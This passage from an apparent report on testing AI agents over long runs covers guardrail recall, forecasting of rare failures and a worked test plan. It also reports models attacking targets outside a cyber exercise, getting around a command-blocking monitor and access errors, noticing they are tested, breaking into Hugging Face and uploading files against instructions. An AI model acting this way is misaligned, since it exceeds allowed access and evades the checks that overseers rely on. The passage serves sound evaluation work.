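Repetition also makes controlled comparisons possible. AISI put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A tester with 20 runs of each kind could easily have missed this thirtyfold difference.

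A short test can begin at a late stage of a task. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI's test starts immediately after such a block, which might come hours into a real run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test, the barrier was a warning from the environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

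These tests cover only situations that someone thought of in advance. The model also starts without a long record of its own failed attempts, which might have made it more persistent, and it may realise that the scene is artificial. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

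### Drawing a curve through several sizes

To predict behaviour on large inputs, a tester can measure it at several smaller sizes, fit a curve and extend it. To check the curve, the tester fits it without the largest size they can test, predicts the result at that size, and only then compares the prediction with the measurement.

Chen, Wu and Hu's results on guardrails allow a crude version of this check. The table below uses each guardrail's recall at 256 and 4,096 words to predict its recall at 32,768. The prediction assumes that the log-odds of catching an unsafe text change by the same amount each time the length doubles. (Using log-odds keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%.)

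| Guardrail | Predicted recall, 32,768 words | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 79% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 82% | 50.3% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 4% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 1% | 0.1% |

Only WildGuard's forecast was within a few points of the measured recall, and WildGuard had almost no recall left to lose. The curve greatly overestimated recall for PolyGuard, which lost 5 points between 256 and 4,096 words and another 37 after that. It underestimated recall for Nemotron, which did slightly better at 32,768 words than at 4,096. A curve through two points is a very simple forecast, and testing more sizes would probably have helped. But sudden drops and levelling off would be hard to forecast even with a better curve.

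When behaviour is steady and then changes suddenly, measurements from the steady stretch contain almost no information about where the change occurs. This applies to the S-shaped curve of in-context learning and to any threshold in the software. If an agent's software compacts the context at 950,000 tokens, results at 10,000 and 900,000 tokens can agree perfectly and still not show what compaction will do. The tester has to find these thresholds from the system's design, for example from the compaction setting or the length of the longest training examples, and then test on both sides of them.

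Behaviour that settles at an equilibrium causes the opposite error. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations on the medical prompt, a straight line through Llama's safety rates at the first and sixth replies reaches zero by the tenth, but 22% of its fifty-first replies were still safe. A tester can instead fit a curve that flattens out, but early measurements barely help to estimate the level at which it flattens, because curves that level off at 0% and at 20% look much the same at first.

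Passing a held-out check therefore doesn't justify a forecast for inputs much larger than those in the check. PolyGuard, for example, might well have passed a check that stopped at 4,096 words.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A rare failure can also be absent from a test but appear in use, where there are many more requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occur.

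The method relies on the fact that a model's replies are partly random. A model that declines a request may still have one chance in 100,000 of complying if someone sends the same request again. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. They forecast it for the riskiest requests in four steps:

1. Estimate p for every request in the test, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how probable the model considers one particular harmful reply.
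2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 a p of one in 10,000. −ln p then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have a p of roughly 1 in 60. A tester who sent the first 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

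Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

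Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate, but a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

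The method extrapolates to more requests, but not to longer ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when that distribution changes, as it does when inputs get longer. A tester could forecast the worst result across 100,000 long documents from 1,000 long documents, but not from 1,000 short ones.

Measuring probabilities instead of counting failures might still help testers predict failures that appear as inputs grow. In the earlier example of in-context learning, no failures have appeared after ten observations, but the log-odds of the unusual behaviour have already risen by 0.095 per observation. A tester who could read the model's output probabilities might therefore predict the change before it appears. The discount that Bigelow and colleagues found would make this increase nonlinear, so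 the tester would need measurements at several sizes to estimate the discount. This method would not predict failures caused by compaction, because compaction happens all at once.

### What developers and outside testers cover now

In its July 2026 account of long-running models, OpenAI wrote that a test is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of runs in real use. The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September, partly follows this advice. Its Production Benchmarks use difficult conversations that represent real usage, which is messier than invented test cases. In some of the hardest conversations, no single message reveals that the user may intend harm.

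For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the card also reports results from extended conversations with a simulated user. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. It doesn't measure how many conversations contain a violation, because the violations could be spread over many conversations or clustered in a few.

OpenAI's descriptions of these conversations and of its multi-turn attacks don't give the number of turns, so readers can't tell whether the results cover twenty turns or two thousand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories", but doesn't say how long those were.

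The card's largest test built from real usage simulates Codex use at OpenAI. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. A language model imitated the tools, and a monitor rated each result for misaligned behaviour. At severity 3 or above, which covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

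This method gives models histories of realistic length and content while paying for only one new turn per task. It has several limits as a test of long use:

- Various models produced the original conversations, so the simulation can't show whether Astra's own mistakes build up over a run.
- If OpenAI divided the tasks into five equal groups by length, each group would contain about seven of Astra's 34 flags, too few to reveal any but a steep trend.
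- Astra's rate of 0.063% applies to one turn. At a constant, independent risk, about 6% of sessions with 100 such turns would contain a serious flag.
- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

The simulation was otherwise fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would have done so about 50% of the time.

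Outside evaluators usually see less of a model's real working conditions than developers do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them have tested saved versions of a model through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. They also have limited time. Apollo had only three days with Astra, so it could not test a week's work.

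An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In the first, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Long runs are therefore hard to judge, even for specialists.

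Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and list agents' logs among the documents evaluators could examine. With those logs, evaluators could study runs that had already lasted for days instead of producing new ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. This requirement concerns who does the testing, and an independent evaluator who used only short prompts would leave long use no better tested than before.

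### A test plan for one restriction

Suppose a company's office agent runs on GPT-6 Astra and has a standing rule never to send documents outside the company without approval. The agent could realistically break this rule. In another incident that Fried and Sabin describe, OpenAI's agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it, although they had been told to use only local files. The company wants to know whether its agent will still follow the rule late in a long job.

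The company starts with its logs, which record how much text was in the context each time the agent sent a document. Suppose the median context length was 10,000 tokens, the 90th percentile was 50,000, the 99th was 200,000, and the maximum was 800,000. The company tests at these four lengths and at 2,000 tokens, which represents the usual short test.

Next it writes 200 cases. Each has the rule at the start, then a stretch of earlier work, then a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. Each case also has a harmless version that ends instead with a request to send the same document to a colleague. The harmless versions test whether the agent can still do the work at each size.

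At every size, the company runs each case with three different histories of the same length:

- real work from the logs, in which the agent kept the rule;
- unrelated, neutral documents;
- the same real work, edited so that the agent broke the rule three times.

Comparing the neutral histories of different sizes shows the effect of length. Comparing real work with neutral text of the same size shows the effect of content, and comparing the edited histories with the originals shows the effect of bad examples. Testing 200 cases with two requests, three histories and five sizes requires 6,000 replies.

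The company also has to check its judge. The earlier work is fixed, so the judge needs to read only the rule and the agent's final turn, which are about equally long at every size. A program can detect an email to an outside address, and a language model can look for less obvious breaches, such as a public link. To measure the judge's error rate at each size, people then label 100 final turns from that size without knowing how long the history was. If the error rates differ between sizes, the company corrects for them.

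The company uses results from the four smaller sizes to forecast the result at 800,000 tokens, and records the forecast before running those cases. If the forecast is wrong, the company reports the measured rate and stops using the curve.

Two more tests cover what fixed histories leave out. To test compaction, the company gives the agent's normal software 200 histories of a million tokens, lets the software shorten them as it would in ordinary use, and then makes the same two requests. The company also carries out 100 live runs in which the agent does its own work until the context reaches 200,000 tokens. If the agent breaks the rule much more often in these runs than it did with fixed histories of the same length, its own behaviour during the run is probably making violations more likely.

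*GPT-6 Astra Text Generation*, a price list from the reseller APIYI, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. The estimates below assume that each reply to a test request uses 2,000 output tokens and that people are paid $60 an hour.

| Part of the test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 6,000 replies at five sizes | $13,300 |
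| 200 histories that trigger compaction | $2,100 |
| 100 live runs to 200,000 tokens | $10,400 |
| A language model as judge | $300 |
| 100 hours of labelling by people | $6,000 |
| Total | $32,100 |

The total does not include the work of writing the cases. The largest of the five sizes accounts for three-quarters of their input cost. Running the 200 cases and their twins at 2,000 tokens with one kind of history would cost about $48, which explains much of the appeal of short tests.

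The live runs stop at 200,000 tokens because the model rereads the whole context at every step, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the run's length. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run to 200,000 tokens takes 100 steps and reads about 10 million tokens, which costs $101. A run to 800,000 tokens takes 400 steps and reads 160 million, which costs about $1,600. A single reply after a fixed history of 800,000 tokens costs about $8. Many providers charge less for text they have stored from the previous step, which would make live runs considerably cheaper.

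With 200 cases per condition, the test would detect a fall in obedience from 98% to 90%, but not one from 98% to 96%. If the agent never broke the rule after 800,000 tokens of real work, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule less than 1.5% of the time when it receives a request like those in the test after up to 800,000 tokens of work like that in the logs.

The claim covers one request, so it doesn't establish that whole runs are safe. If a run contained 50 such requests and the actual risk were 1.5% each time, the chance of at least one breach would be 53%. To lower the bound to 0.1% per request, the company would need about 3,000 clean cases at the largest size, which would cost roughly $24,000. Even then, the claim would not cover longer jobs in which the software compacts the context several times.

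A software change can also invalidate part of the test. When OpenAI released Astra, it introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context once the window fills. Earlier models had relied on compaction. A company that switched methods would have to repeat the million-token cases.
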